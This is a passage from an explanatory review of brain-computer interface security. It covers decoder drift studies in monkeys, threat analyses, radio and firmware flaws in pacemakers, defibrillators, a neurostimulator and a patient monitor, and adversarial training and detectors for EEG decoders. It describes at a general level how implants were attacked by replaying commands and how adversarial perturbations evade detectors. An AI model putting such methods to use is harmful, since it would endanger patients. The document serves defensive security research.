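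Developers also usually fit an intracortical decoder to one person. The electrodes sit near different neurons in each user, so an attacker would probably need that user's recordings. This makes a long archive of one person's recordings valuable to steal or contaminate. Attackers may depend less on a particular user's recordings as developers reuse models across people. *SPINT* already cites work on a "generalist intracortical motor decoder".

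Many speech decoders use a language model to correct the decoded text. *Towards an End-to-End Framework for Invasive Brain Signal Decoding* (2024) describes how the first large-vocabulary system worked. A network estimated which phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, the person was trying to produce, and a language model helped search for the most likely sentence. The language model could undo an attack that changes a few isolated sounds, but it could also make a successful attack harder to notice, because the wrong sentence would still be fluent. For example, "I can breathe" and "I can't breathe" are both ordinary English, so a language model is unlikely to rule out either.

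### Two monkeys and months of recordings

The best indirect evidence comes from natural changes in the signal. Sussillo and colleagues wanted a decoder that would keep working when electrodes failed or recordings drifted. They tried to prepare it for future changes in advance instead of updating it during use. The handwriting decoder in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023), by contrast, recalibrates itself during use.

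Two rhesus monkeys, R and L, moved a cursor to targets on a screen, first with a hand and later through the decoder. Monkey R had two 96-electrode arrays in the parts of the cortex that plan and control movement, and monkey L had one.

Sussillo and colleagues tested a new decoder, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next. They trained one network per monkey on many months of recordings, randomly raising and lowering the spike counts so that the network would not rely too heavily on any particular pattern. They compared the new decoder with a Kalman filter, a standard decoder that assumes a linear relationship between spikes and movement.

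| Test | Kalman filter trained on | Result for monkey R | Result for monkey L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings, fit to hand velocity (r²) | The same day | 0.81, compared with 0.57 | 0.84, compared with 0.52 |
| Live control with informative electrodes switched off | The same day | 52% more targets per minute | 92% more targets per minute |
| Live control after a gap of months in the training data | The same months as the network | 105% more targets per minute | 32% more targets per minute |
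| Live control in normal conditions | The same day | Targets reached 7.3% faster | Targets reached 10.8% faster |

The stored recordings covered 154 days over 22 months for monkey R and 250 days over 34 months for monkey L. In the second test, the researchers set the counts from the most informative electrodes to zero without retraining the decoder. The network's performance fell only modestly when they zeroed up to three of these electrodes for monkey R or up to five for monkey L.

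For the third test, they withheld the most recent months of recordings and tested each monkey on six days. A Kalman filter trained only on the last day before the gap failed completely on four of the six days for monkey R and on all six for monkey L. The network was usable every day. Its advantage over a filter trained on the same long history was clear for monkey R, but for monkey L it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.45).

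These results are stronger evidence than a simulation because the monkeys controlled the cursor live and the researchers alternated between decoders within each session. But the researchers tested only two monkeys, and the monkeys' recordings were more stable than those from people, which can change within hours. In 2016, it was still unknown whether old recordings would help human users as much. *ALIGN* still called drift a major challenge for implants in 2026.

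### Why tolerating drift is not the same as resisting an attack

This evidence has limits because training made the network robust to changes similar to those in its training data. When Sussillo and colleagues switched off electrodes, training on a longer history of recordings did not appear to help, since those electrodes had never failed in the past. Randomly changing the spike counts during training did help, because it exposed the network to low counts on some electrodes.

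An attacker would look for changes the network had not encountered. If the linear example used earlier for EEG is applied to one spike count from each of 256 electrodes, a designed change moves the decoder's score about √256 = 16 times as far as random changes of the same size. With 36 successive counts from each electrode, there are as many inputs as in the P300 example, and the factor is again 96. These figures are only illustrative, because real spike counts change in whole numbers and the network is not linear.

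The electrode test was harsher than ordinary drift because the researchers deliberately removed the most useful signals, but they did not try to steer the cursor. A decoder could tolerate the loss of several electrodes and still send the cursor the wrong way when the counts from the remaining electrodes change in a coordinated pattern. The study measured how many targets the monkeys reached and did not test whether someone else could choose the cursor's direction.

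Sussillo and colleagues point out that users adjust their brain activity when they see the cursor move, so tests on stored recordings predict live control poorly. A user might correct for a steady push on the cursor but have no time to correct for a sudden one. A simulated attack on stored spikes would be a useful first experiment, but it could overstate or understate the danger.

### Two analyses of future threats

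Two recent analyses cover implants in detail. Most of what they describe is a projection from other systems.

Schroder and colleagues (2025) modeled a typical patient with a wireless implant who faces opportunistic attackers with little skill. They sorted threats by type of access, from touching the device to reaching it over the internet, and gave physical access less attention because the device is inside the body. Their list of seven consequences includes stolen data, unwanted movement and incorrect speech. They judge that AI would amplify all seven, but give no measurements or probabilities.

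They also call adversarial machine learning "the primary risk to BCI devices" for now, and recommend that regulators require developers to prove they have trained decoders against it. The main demonstration they cite is the flickering Pong game, in which seven people used EEG. That demonstration does not support ranking this risk above stolen passwords or faulty updates for someone with an implant. Their warning that one breach could affect millions of users applies to a future market, since they also say BCIs are not yet generally available.

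The July 2026 review by Bagley and colleagues covers more routes of attack, from chip factories to cloud servers. Three of its four authors belong to the Cerberus Neurosecurity Research Institute, which has an interest in people seeing neurosecurity as important. That is a reason to check how strong the evidence is for each threat, though it does not make their analysis wrong. Schroder and colleagues, who are based mainly at Yale, declare no commercial or financial conflicts.

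The table shows the kind of evidence that one or both analyses cite for several threats. None of it comes from an attack on an intracortical decoder.

| Threat | Evidence cited |
|---|---|
| Small perturbations or backdoors that change a decoder's output | Stored EEG |
| False brain signals sent by radio | EEG equipment |
| Misleading images on a screen | Live EEG |
| Malicious stimulation of neurons | Simulated mouse cortex |
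| Remote control of an implant | An attack on an insulin pump |
| Ransomware that disables a brain implant | Attacks on ordinary computer systems |
| Reconstruction of private information from shared neural data | No published demonstration on neural data |

Bagley and colleagues say they know of no published example of the last threat, but they call such attacks "inevitable". They argue that neural recordings mix many kinds of information and that deep learning models can leak their training data. These are good reasons to take precautions, but they do not show how much an attacker could recover from a particular implant.

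Some of the projections are specific enough to test. Bagley and colleagues warn that an attacker could shift a decoder's inputs gradually, so that users mistake the attack for natural drift. Researchers could try this on stored intracortical recordings and check whether monitoring software can tell the attack from natural drift.

The shortage of direct evidence already matters for clinical trials. *Mind the gap*, a paper on the oversight of implanted BCI research, lists hacking as a risk to participants but supports part of its case with EEG studies. It also notes that most of the review boards that approve such trials have no cybersecurity expert, so they may not recognize the risks an implant adds.

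## Radio and firmware flaws in implants and patient monitors

Nobody has published an attack on an intracortical decoder, but researchers have confirmed security flaws in implanted pacemakers, defibrillators and neurostimulators. Neurostimulators send electrical pulses to the brain or nerves to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and chronic pain. None of these devices turns brain activity into words or movements, but a wireless implanted decoder would also have a radio link and rewritable firmware. These are flaws in marketed devices, the fourth grade of evidence.

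### Defibrillators and a neurostimulator

Doctors adjust an implant with an external programmer that sends it radio commands. In 2008, Halperin and colleagues showed that attackers could also send commands to an implanted defibrillator. Researchers at KU Leuven later found that newer models were vulnerable too. *Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices*, Eduard Marin's 2018 doctoral thesis there, describes defibrillators whose manufacturer had disguised the transmitted data. The researchers still decoded the messages by listening to the transmissions. They demonstrated attacks on the defibrillator's availability and the patient's privacy, and found evidence that replayed and forged commands would also work.

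The findings applied to at least ten types of defibrillator then on the market. A programmer normally has to be close to the patient to start a session, but the team found workarounds that would let an attacker send commands from several meters away.

In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, Marin, Singelée and colleagues (2018) examined a widely used commercial neurostimulator and found that its messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated. Anyone who received the messages could read them, and the implant could not verify who had sent a command. The team could change any of the device's settings by recording genuine commands and sending them again. They could also write their own commands. A blog summary, also titled *Securing wireless neurostimulators* (2018), adds that one forged command could work on other patients' devices.

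The researchers warned that an attacker could raise the voltage reaching the brain. Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) quotes them as saying this could stop a patient from speaking or moving, cause irreversible brain damage or threaten the patient's life. They inferred these consequences from what the settings control and did not test them on a person. They kept the device's model and manufacturer secret to discourage copycats.

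The neurostimulator's link was short-range, so an attacker would have to get closer to it than to the defibrillators. The team had a genuine device programmer, but according to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018), they argue that an attacker without one could do the same more slowly. Unlike the speller attacks, the method required no recordings of the victim's brain activity and no knowledge of how a decoder would interpret them.

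*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) describes a March 2019 warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about Medtronic defibrillators, whose radio link also lacked encryption and authentication.

### A key made from brain activity

Encryption would stop strangers from reading or forging commands, but it needs a secret key shared only by the implant and the programmer. Implants usually lack the hardware to generate good random numbers, and they have no screen or keyboard for exchanging a password.

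Marin and colleagues proposed making the key from the patient's own brain activity. The implant would measure the local field potential, the combined electrical activity around a group of neurons, and use its least predictable details as random bits. Nobody can measure this signal from a distance. The blog summary gives an estimated randomness of 0.91 per bit, where a fair coin toss scores 1. By that measure, a 128-bit key would be about as unpredictable as 116 coin tosses. The example recording came from a mouse.

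The implant would then send the key to the programmer as a weak electrical signal through its metal case and the patient's skin. The programmer would have to touch the skin for about 1.5 seconds to receive the signal, and someone a few centimeters away could not pick it up. Each session would use a new key, so a stolen one would soon be useless.

This approach, called touch-to-access, assumes that patients will notice a stranger pressing a device against them. The researchers left out attacks from a hacked smartwatch already on the patient's wrist. The design also needs small hardware changes, so a software update alone could not add it to existing implants.

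### Strangers and emergency doctors

A password would be a simpler way to keep strangers out, but it could also lock out a doctor treating an unconscious patient in another city. Marin and colleagues, quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers propose scheme to secure brain implants*, therefore say implants should have "permissive access control."

Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020), in *IMDfence*, agree that a patient's safety comes before the security of the device. But they warn against an emergency mode that drops all protection, because an attacker could trick the implant into entering it. They sort earlier proposals into four groups:

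| Approach | How emergency staff get in | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Body signal | Their programmer measures the same signal as the implant, such as the heartbeat | An attacker may be able to measure it too |
| Companion device | They move the patient's phone or watch away from the implant | The implant is unprotected without it, and the patient must always carry it |
| Distance or touch | They hold the programmer close to the patient or against the skin | Anyone who gets that close can do the same |
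| Token | They use a key stored on a bracelet or card | The patient may lose it or not be wearing it |

The heartbeat is a particularly weak secret. The blog summary notes that an ordinary webcam can measure the intervals between beats.

The conflict is currently more theoretical than practical. Siddiqi and colleagues say that commercial implants have no true emergency access, because paramedics may not know which model a patient has and cannot carry a programmer from every manufacturer. Solving this would require a common standard. Someone without a programmer can use a magnet to switch off treatment in most cardiac devices or return them to a default setting, but a stranger could do the same.

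Siddiqi and colleagues propose IMDfence, a system that handles normal visits and emergencies differently. In a hospital, a doctor inserts a personal smart card into the programmer and types a PIN, and a hospital server verifies both before the implant accepts commands. In an emergency without an internet connection, the programmer must touch the patient's skin instead, and the paramedic has fewer permissions than a technician would. In both cases, the implant stores a digital signature with each command that changes its settings, so a doctor who gave a harmful command could not easily deny it later.

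A dishonest doctor could in principle overwrite the stored signatures. In an example calculated by Siddiqi and colleagues, the doctor would have to send 456 more commands to erase the evidence of one command, and that unusual number would look suspicious.

For neurostimulators, which they call "less critical", they also offer a version that requires only touch in an emergency, with no smart card or signature. This is easier for paramedics, but calling these devices "less critical" is questionable given the brain damage that Marin and colleagues warn about. If someone misused this emergency mode, investigators would not have a signature showing who did it.

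### Protections with their own flaws

IMDGuard, a design from 2011, used a wearable "guardian" to control access to a heart implant. The two devices agreed on a key by measuring the same heart signal, and emergency staff could access the implant by removing the guardian. In 2013, Rostami, Burleson and colleagues found that an attacker who intercepted and altered the pairing messages could reduce the key's effective length from 129 bits to 86. The weakened key was still hard to guess, but it had nearly nine trillion times fewer possible values. The weakness came from how the devices exchanged messages, so a less predictable heart signal would not have removed it.

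Marin's thesis reports serious weaknesses in two published pairing protocols besides IMDGuard, and concludes that most defenses based on body signals rely on underestimates of what attackers can do.

Siddiqi and colleagues checked IMDfence with a program that searches a protocol's description for ways to intercept, alter or replay messages. Such a program can catch mistakes that people miss, but its results depend on the designers' assumptions. The designers of IMDfence assumed that attackers could not extract the keys stored in a stolen card or programmer, that staff would report thefts, and that patients would push away a stranger who tried to touch them.

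Authentication can also give attackers a way to drain an implant's battery, because the implant uses power to check every login request, even those it rejects. *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* (2019) puts the usual working life of an implant at around a decade. The blog summary describes earlier research by Hei and colleagues in which an attack reduced battery life from several years to a few weeks. Replacing a non-rechargeable battery requires surgery.

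Under the IMDfence protocol, the implant uses 59.6 microjoules to authenticate a programmer. Siddiqi and colleagues assume that a pacemaker uses 20 microjoules per heartbeat, so one login takes about as much energy as three beats. That is trivial at a checkup, but an attacker could drain the battery by sending requests continuously. They propose powering the check with energy from the incoming radio signal, so that the implant draws on its battery only after it has authenticated the programmer. A second processor can handle the requests so that they don't interrupt treatment.

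IMDfence would increase an implant's total energy use by less than 7 percent, according to an estimate that combines measurements on a low-power chip with typical figures for pacemakers. The estimate does not come from a working implant, but it weakens the common argument that implants have too little energy for strong security.

### The Abbott pacemaker recall

A battery-draining flaw was one reason for the 2017 recall of about 465,000 US pacemakers. The case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, a short-selling investment firm, published research by the security company MedSec on heart devices from St. Jude Medical. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so Muddy Waters had a financial reason to make the flaws sound alarming. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the reported conditions could disrupt the radio link but saw no effect on the device's essential functions.

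The FDA nevertheless confirmed the flaws, according to *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018). By then Abbott had bought St. Jude and had to repair that company's products.

*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes three flaws. A nearby attacker could bypass the pacemaker's authentication and send it commands, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Some models also sent patient information without encryption. CISA rated the authentication flaw the most serious, at 7.5 out of 10, and judged that exploiting the flaws would take a high level of skill.

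*Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) describes Abbott's remedy, a firmware update. The recall did not involve removing any pacemakers, and both Abbott and the FDA advised against replacing them. Patients went to a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that kept pacing at 67 beats per minute. Abbott recommended that patients who depend on constant pacing have the update at a facility with temporary pacing equipment and a replacement device available.

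In April 2018, Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators. This carried a different risk, because a defibrillator cannot deliver a shock during the update. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) explains that the programmer does not offer the update if it detects a fast heart rate, since the patient might soon need treatment.

### The risk of patching and the risk of waiting

The FDA's 2017 notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gave failure rates from earlier firmware updates. Two years later, Abbott published complication rates for about 406,000 cybersecurity updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. The table converts both sets of percentages into cases per million updates.

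| Outcome | Source of the rate | Cases per million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Old firmware reloaded after an incomplete update | Earlier updates | 1,610 |
| Programmed settings lost | Earlier updates | 230 |
| Complete loss of function | Earlier updates | 30 |
| Discomfort from backup pacing | Cybersecurity updates | 200 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness | Cybersecurity updates | 70 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | Cybersecurity updates | 2 |
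| Further surgery | Cybersecurity updates | 40 |

The last four rows correspond to about 81, 28, 1 and 16 people. Some of the operations were on defibrillators with an existing hardware fault that left them stuck in backup mode after the update. Abbott expected new programmer software to detect the fault and roughly halve the rate of surgery. These figures come from Abbott, which was encouraging doctors to install the update, but they are the most direct evidence of the update's results.

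No attacks are known, and the American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known harm to patients from the flaws in any of the 465,000 pacemakers. If attacks struck patients independently and doctors recognized every one, zero attacks among 465,000 people would make a rate above about 6 per million unlikely (3 / 465,000, the standard 95 percent upper limit). That limit is well below the 40 per million who needed surgery after an update.

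Dr. Pimentel, a doctor at The University of Kansas Health System, similarly advised patients against the update because he judged the risk of causing a new pacing problem to be "far greater than the risk of a security breach". Figures for the period before the update give this view some support.

But both assumptions behind the calculation could be wrong. Someone who developed a working attack could use it on many patients in a short time, so years without an attack are weak evidence about the next year. A doctor might also mistake an attack for an ordinary device failure. Complications from updates mostly happen one at a time, in a clinic where staff can respond. If surgery is the harm to avoid, patching is worthwhile when the chance of an equally serious attack during the rest of the device's life is above 1 in 25,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. For a patient who is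 already at the clinic and does not depend on constant pacing, the small known risk of an update seems worth accepting, but the evidence does not show that waiting was reckless.

Abbott estimated that about 25 percent of its active devices had the update by September 2019, two years after the first release. Together with the 406,000 updates, this implies that more than a million devices were still running old firmware.

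The earlier patch for the home unit that relays data from the implant spread much faster. Saxon, who chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, reports in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that it reached more than 80 percent of actively monitored patients within two months because Abbott could send it remotely. Saxon adds that only about 25 percent of pacemaker patients who had visited a clinic since the warning had received the firmware. The need for an appointment therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Many doctors or patients must have decided against the update, put it off or not discussed it.

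Some devices cannot be patched. Menon describes 11 Medtronic insulin pump models that the company recalled in 2019 because no update could remove the risk.

### Shocks from a defense against attacks

Abbott's two patches rolled out at different speeds, which created a new problem. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), a press release from the publisher Elsevier, describes a woman who went to an emergency department after her defibrillator had shocked her twice without warning. Her home unit probably had the new software, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware.

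The home unit had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The defibrillator's software treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode, in which the device shocks any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. The woman had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that had raised her heart rate above 150, and her usual settings would have accounted for this. Her doctors concluded that the shocks were most likely a response to atrial fibrillation and not to a life-threatening rhythm, but they could not confirm this because the device recorded no heart signal in backup mode.

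They restored her settings and installed the new firmware. They called hers the first reported case but expected others, because almost 75 percent of the affected Abbott defibrillators had the same combination of new home software and old firmware.

Patients who declined the firmware update did not keep their old level of risk, because the home unit had changed without a clinic visit. The documented harm to patients in the Abbott episode came from security measures and their side effects, and no one has traced any harm to an attacker. In this case, the default backup mode was unsafe for the patient. A detector that changes treatment when it suspects an attack needs a backup mode that is safe for the particular patient.

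### The Contec patient monitor

A device that accepts new software must also check where that software comes from. According to Menon, the FDA warned in October 2018 that the Medtronic devices used to program heart implants did not check that their connection was secure before downloading updates. A more disputed case involved patient monitors, the bedside screens that show heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels.

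On January 30, 2025, CISA and the FDA warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a patient monitor from the Chinese company Contec that other companies resell under their own names. CISA had analyzed the firmware and reported that the monitor tried to contact an internet address written permanently into its code. The monitor could download files from that address and run them without checking them, and it could send patient data there. Public records linked the address to a university, not to Contec or a hospital.

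CISA called this a backdoor, which here means a hidden way into a device, unlike the backdoors in EEG decoders. The agency thought it was unlikely to be a clumsy update system, because the function did not check the files or track versions, and it overwrote software without telling the hospital.

The security company Claroty examined the monitor and disagreed, concluding that the function was most likely a badly insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. Its researchers found the same address in manuals from Contec and its resellers, which told hospitals to assign it to the central computer that collects data from their monitors. On this reading, the monitor was meant to connect to a computer on the hospital's own network, but would try to reach the outside address if the hospital had not set one up.

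The manuals are good evidence that Contec was not hiding the address. They do not prove what the developers intended or explain why a medical device should run files from any computer without checking them. CISA's observations fit malice and carelessness equally well, since either could produce the same code.

The dispute affects how far hospitals should trust Contec's other products, but matters much less for what they should do with this monitor. Claroty also regarded it as a serious risk. Anyone controlling the address, or a computer using that address on the hospital's network, might be able to change what the monitor displays. A false normal reading could delay treatment, and a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment.

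No patch was available when the warnings came out, although US law by then required makers of new connected devices to plan for security updates. The FDA told users who relied on the monitor's remote features to unplug it and switch to another. Others could keep using it at the bedside if they unplugged its network cable and turned off any wireless connection. The agency knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents linked to the flaws.

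## Adversarial training, detection and certificates for EEG decoders

An EEG decoder that misreads slightly altered recordings is harder to repair than a pacemaker that accepts a stranger's commands. The manufacturer can fix the pacemaker with new firmware, but the decoder's weakness comes from how it learned to classify all recordings. Shielding can keep some false signals away from the electrodes, but it cannot stop someone from changing the data later. Researchers have therefore tried to train decoders that tolerate altered recordings, build programs that detect the alterations, and prove limits on how much an alteration can change a decoder's output.

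### Training on the worst case

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a decoder's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the most damaging altered version of each trial:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a trial, y its correct label and θ the decoder's parameters. The perturbation δ can be no larger than the budget ε. The developer looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most (the "max" part), then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered trial (the "min" part), and repeats both steps many times.

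Finding the exact maximum is rarely practical for a neural network, so developers approximate it with a known attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every value by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss, like the designed change in the linear example at the start. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and usually finds a more damaging perturbation. A decoder trained only against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

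The linear example also shows why this training can reduce accuracy on unaltered recordings. The worst perturbation shifted the score by ε times the combined size of all the weights, which came to 0.92. Adversarial training favors smaller weights because they reduce that shift. It also makes the decoder less likely to use any feature that an attacker could reverse within the budget, even if that feature helps when nobody is attacking. A decoder that combines many weak features, as EEG decoders often do, could lose a lot of accuracy this way.

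### Where accuracy fell and where it rose

*Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) evaluates five forms of adversarial training on three large EEG datasets. *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) systematically compares defenses. Later work cites it for the finding that robust training lowers accuracy on clean recordings.

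*Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) reports a way to avoid that loss. Before adversarial training, ABAT adjusts recordings from different people or sessions so that their overall statistics match. The study used five datasets and three neural networks, and tested them with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. On recordings of imagined movements of four kinds, EEGNet had the following accuracy when nobody was attacking:

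| Recordings | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 60.8% | About 56% |
| Aligned | 69.8% | Up to 73.3% |

Most of the improvement came from alignment, which added 9 percentage points without adversarial training. Adversarial training then added at most 3.5 points. Training with larger perturbations reduced accuracy on aligned recordings to between 65 and 69 percent, below the 69.8 percent reached with ordinary training, although the article describes the benefit as holding "regardless of the perturbation magnitude".

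*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) used a harder test, in which the decoder had to work for a new person without calibration. SAFE is a form of federated learning that includes adversarial training. It also slightly alters the decoder's parameters during training, to make its output less sensitive to small changes, and uses batch normalization, which rescales the data using the average and spread of the current group of trials. This rescaling helps the decoder handle differences between people.

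The researchers compared SAFE with 14 other training methods on five datasets, using EEGNet throughout. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean recordings for SAFE and two of the others. In the last two datasets, people watched for rare targets, as they do with a P300 speller.

| Task | People | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | 10 | 38.9% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
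| Four imagined movements | 9 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Two imagined movements | 14 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Rare targets, healthy people | 10 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Rare targets, patients with ALS | 8 | 70.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |

Adversarial training alone reduced accuracy on four of the five datasets, by almost 10 points in the worst case. Jia and colleagues aligned the recordings for every method, so alignment evidently does not always prevent this loss when the decoder is used on a new person. SAFE was more accurate than ordinary training on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 3.0 points.

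To find out which parts of SAFE were responsible, the researchers removed them one at a time on two of the datasets. They averaged the results over three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) and over two black-box attacks. The white-box perturbations were at most 5 percent of the signal's typical amplitude (a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 26 decibels), and the black-box perturbations were at most 10 percent.

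| Task | Federated training | No attack | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | No added measures | 36% | 10% | 26% |
| Six imagined movements | Normalization only | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| Six imagined movements | Full SAFE | 42% | 28% | 41% |
| Rare targets, healthy people | No added measures | 77% | 67% | 70% |
| Rare targets, healthy people | Normalization only | 81% | 71% | 79% |
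| Rare targets, healthy people | Full SAFE | 82% | 75% | 80% |

The gain on clean recordings came mainly from normalization, much as it did from alignment in the 2024 study. The perturbation-based measures then more than doubled accuracy under white-box attack for six movements, from 13 to 28 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. The decoder still lost a third of its accuracy under attack. Even without an attack, it was wrong more often than right, which would make it unsuitable for steering a wheelchair.

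With normalization only, the decoder's accuracy barely fell under black-box attack but dropped to 13 percent under white-box attack. The decoder was therefore very vulnerable, and the black-box attacks had failed to find its weaknesses. Black-box results can therefore overstate robustness. Both black-box attacks repeatedly query the decoder instead of training a substitute model, which is how Wu and colleagues imagined someone attacking a commercial BCI, so SAFE's resistance to that method is untested. All the attacks altered only the inputs to trained decoders, so the results don't address the risk that a malicious participant in federated learning plants a backdoor.

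### When accuracy rises under attack

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) argue in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* that a small, well-designed network can resist attacks. They converted EEG into images that show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, then compared their lightweight network with three existing ones. They describe two datasets, one from nine people imagining movements and one from 15 patients treated for depression, but give only one set of results. The table shows accuracy for three of the four networks.

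| Network | No attack | After FGSM | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight network | 88.2% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.7% | 6.2% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| EEGNet | 42.4% | 5.3% | 50.8% | 34.4% | 31.4% |

The results in the first two columns look like those of an ordinary attack, but the results in the last three do not. DeepConvNet correctly classified fewer than half of the clean images and more than 99 percent of the altered ones. Resisting an attack could at best keep accuracy unchanged, so it cannot explain why a perturbation designed to cause errors increased accuracy.

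The test at a budget of 0.5 used an attack far weaker than the budget allowed. The image values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray. A decoder has to give the same answer to identical images, so if the four movements are equally common, no decoder can be right more than 25 percent of the time against the strongest attack within that budget. The decoder in the test scored 99.9 percent.

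One possible explanation is label leaking. FGSM usually uses the correct label to choose the direction of its perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to read the label from the perturbation. One of the article's charts refers to a "robust model", which suggests that the last three columns come from networks trained this way, although the article lists adversarial training as future work.

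Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results may look "unusually strong". They attribute the results to the image format, consistent training and averaging the answers of several networks, but none of these can overcome the 25 percent limit. They say they evaluated PGD but report no results for it. Obvious next checks would be a stronger attack, such as PGD, and a larger budget, since accuracy should keep falling as the attacker gains more freedom.

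### Why the attacker has to know the defense

Many attacks calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect the decoder's error. Some defenses make this gradient misleading or impossible to calculate, for example by adding a random step or rounding the input. Standard attacks then fail because they have no reliable gradient to follow, even though the damaging perturbations still exist.

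*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-recognition defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients. The researchers designed attacks specifically for these seven and defeated six completely and one partly.

By 2020, many developers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defenses, most of which had already faced some form of adaptive test. Their result shows that a developer's failure to break their own defense is weak evidence of its robustness, because the developer may have missed a better attack. It does not show that every defense fails, since they chose these 13 as instructive examples.

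The EEG studies meet this standard to different degrees:

| Defense | Attacks with reported results | Was an attack designed around the defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on aligned recordings | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | Largely |
| SAFE | The same three and two black-box attacks | Partly |
| Lightweight network | FGSM | No |
| Three learned detectors (described below) | FGSM, PGD, one other white-box attack and one black-box attack | No |

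Adversarial training is the easiest of these defenses to test fairly. The defense is in the trained parameters, so a strong white-box attack on the finished network already accounts for it. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which helps reveal when a network's gradients are obscured.

In the tests, SAFE processed trials in groups of eight and recalculated its normalization for each group, so its prediction for one trial depended on the other seven. An attacker might exploit this dependence, but Jia and colleagues describe no attack designed to do so. The tests also differ from ordinary use, because a person steering a wheelchair cannot wait for eight four-second trials before the decoder responds.

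Dongrui Wu co-wrote the 2023 benchmark, the SAFE paper and the detector study, as well as many of the original attack papers. Experience with attacks helps in designing defenses, but an independent team's attempts to break these defenses would provide stronger evidence of whether they work.

### Detectors and what they missed

A detector leaves the decoder unchanged and tries to flag altered recordings before the application acts on them. Wu and colleagues mention a study that gave some reason for optimism about detection in medical data. In it, models for medical images were easier to fool than models for ordinary photographs, but the perturbations could also be easier to detect.

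Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, were the first to test detectors on EEG. They adapted three methods from image recognition:

- **Uncertainty** runs the decoder several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary.
- **Neighbor spacing** looks at how a trial's features are spaced relative to those of similar trials.
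- **Class distance** measures how far a trial's features are from the average for the nearest class.

They tested these on error responses from 16 people and imagined movements from nine, using three neural networks. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random altered trial as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The table shows the results for EEGNet on error responses. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a white-box method that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

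| Attack | What the detector was trained on | Uncertainty | Neighbor spacing | Class distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 70% | 82% | 85% |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 31% | 79% | 84% |
| Black-box, using a substitute EEGNet | Black-box | 61% | 77% | 51% |

The detectors worked best on FGSM, whose perturbations were about ten times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. An uncertainty detector trained only on FGSM did worse than chance on Carlini-Wagner, ranking altered trials as less suspicious than clean ones. It had apparently learned the effects specific to FGSM rather than general signs of tampering.

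The black-box result matters more for practical use. That attack cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 65 to 14 percent, yet the class distance detector barely did better than guessing. Chen and Wu conclude that detection suits large perturbations and adversarial training suits small ones. They propose combining the two but did not test the combination.

None of their attacks tried to evade the detectors. Results on images for two of these methods suggest that such attacks would work. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods for images in 2017, including one based on uncertainty, which was the hardest to defeat. The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a defense that used neighbor spacing. EEG might differ from images in this respect, but that would need evidence.

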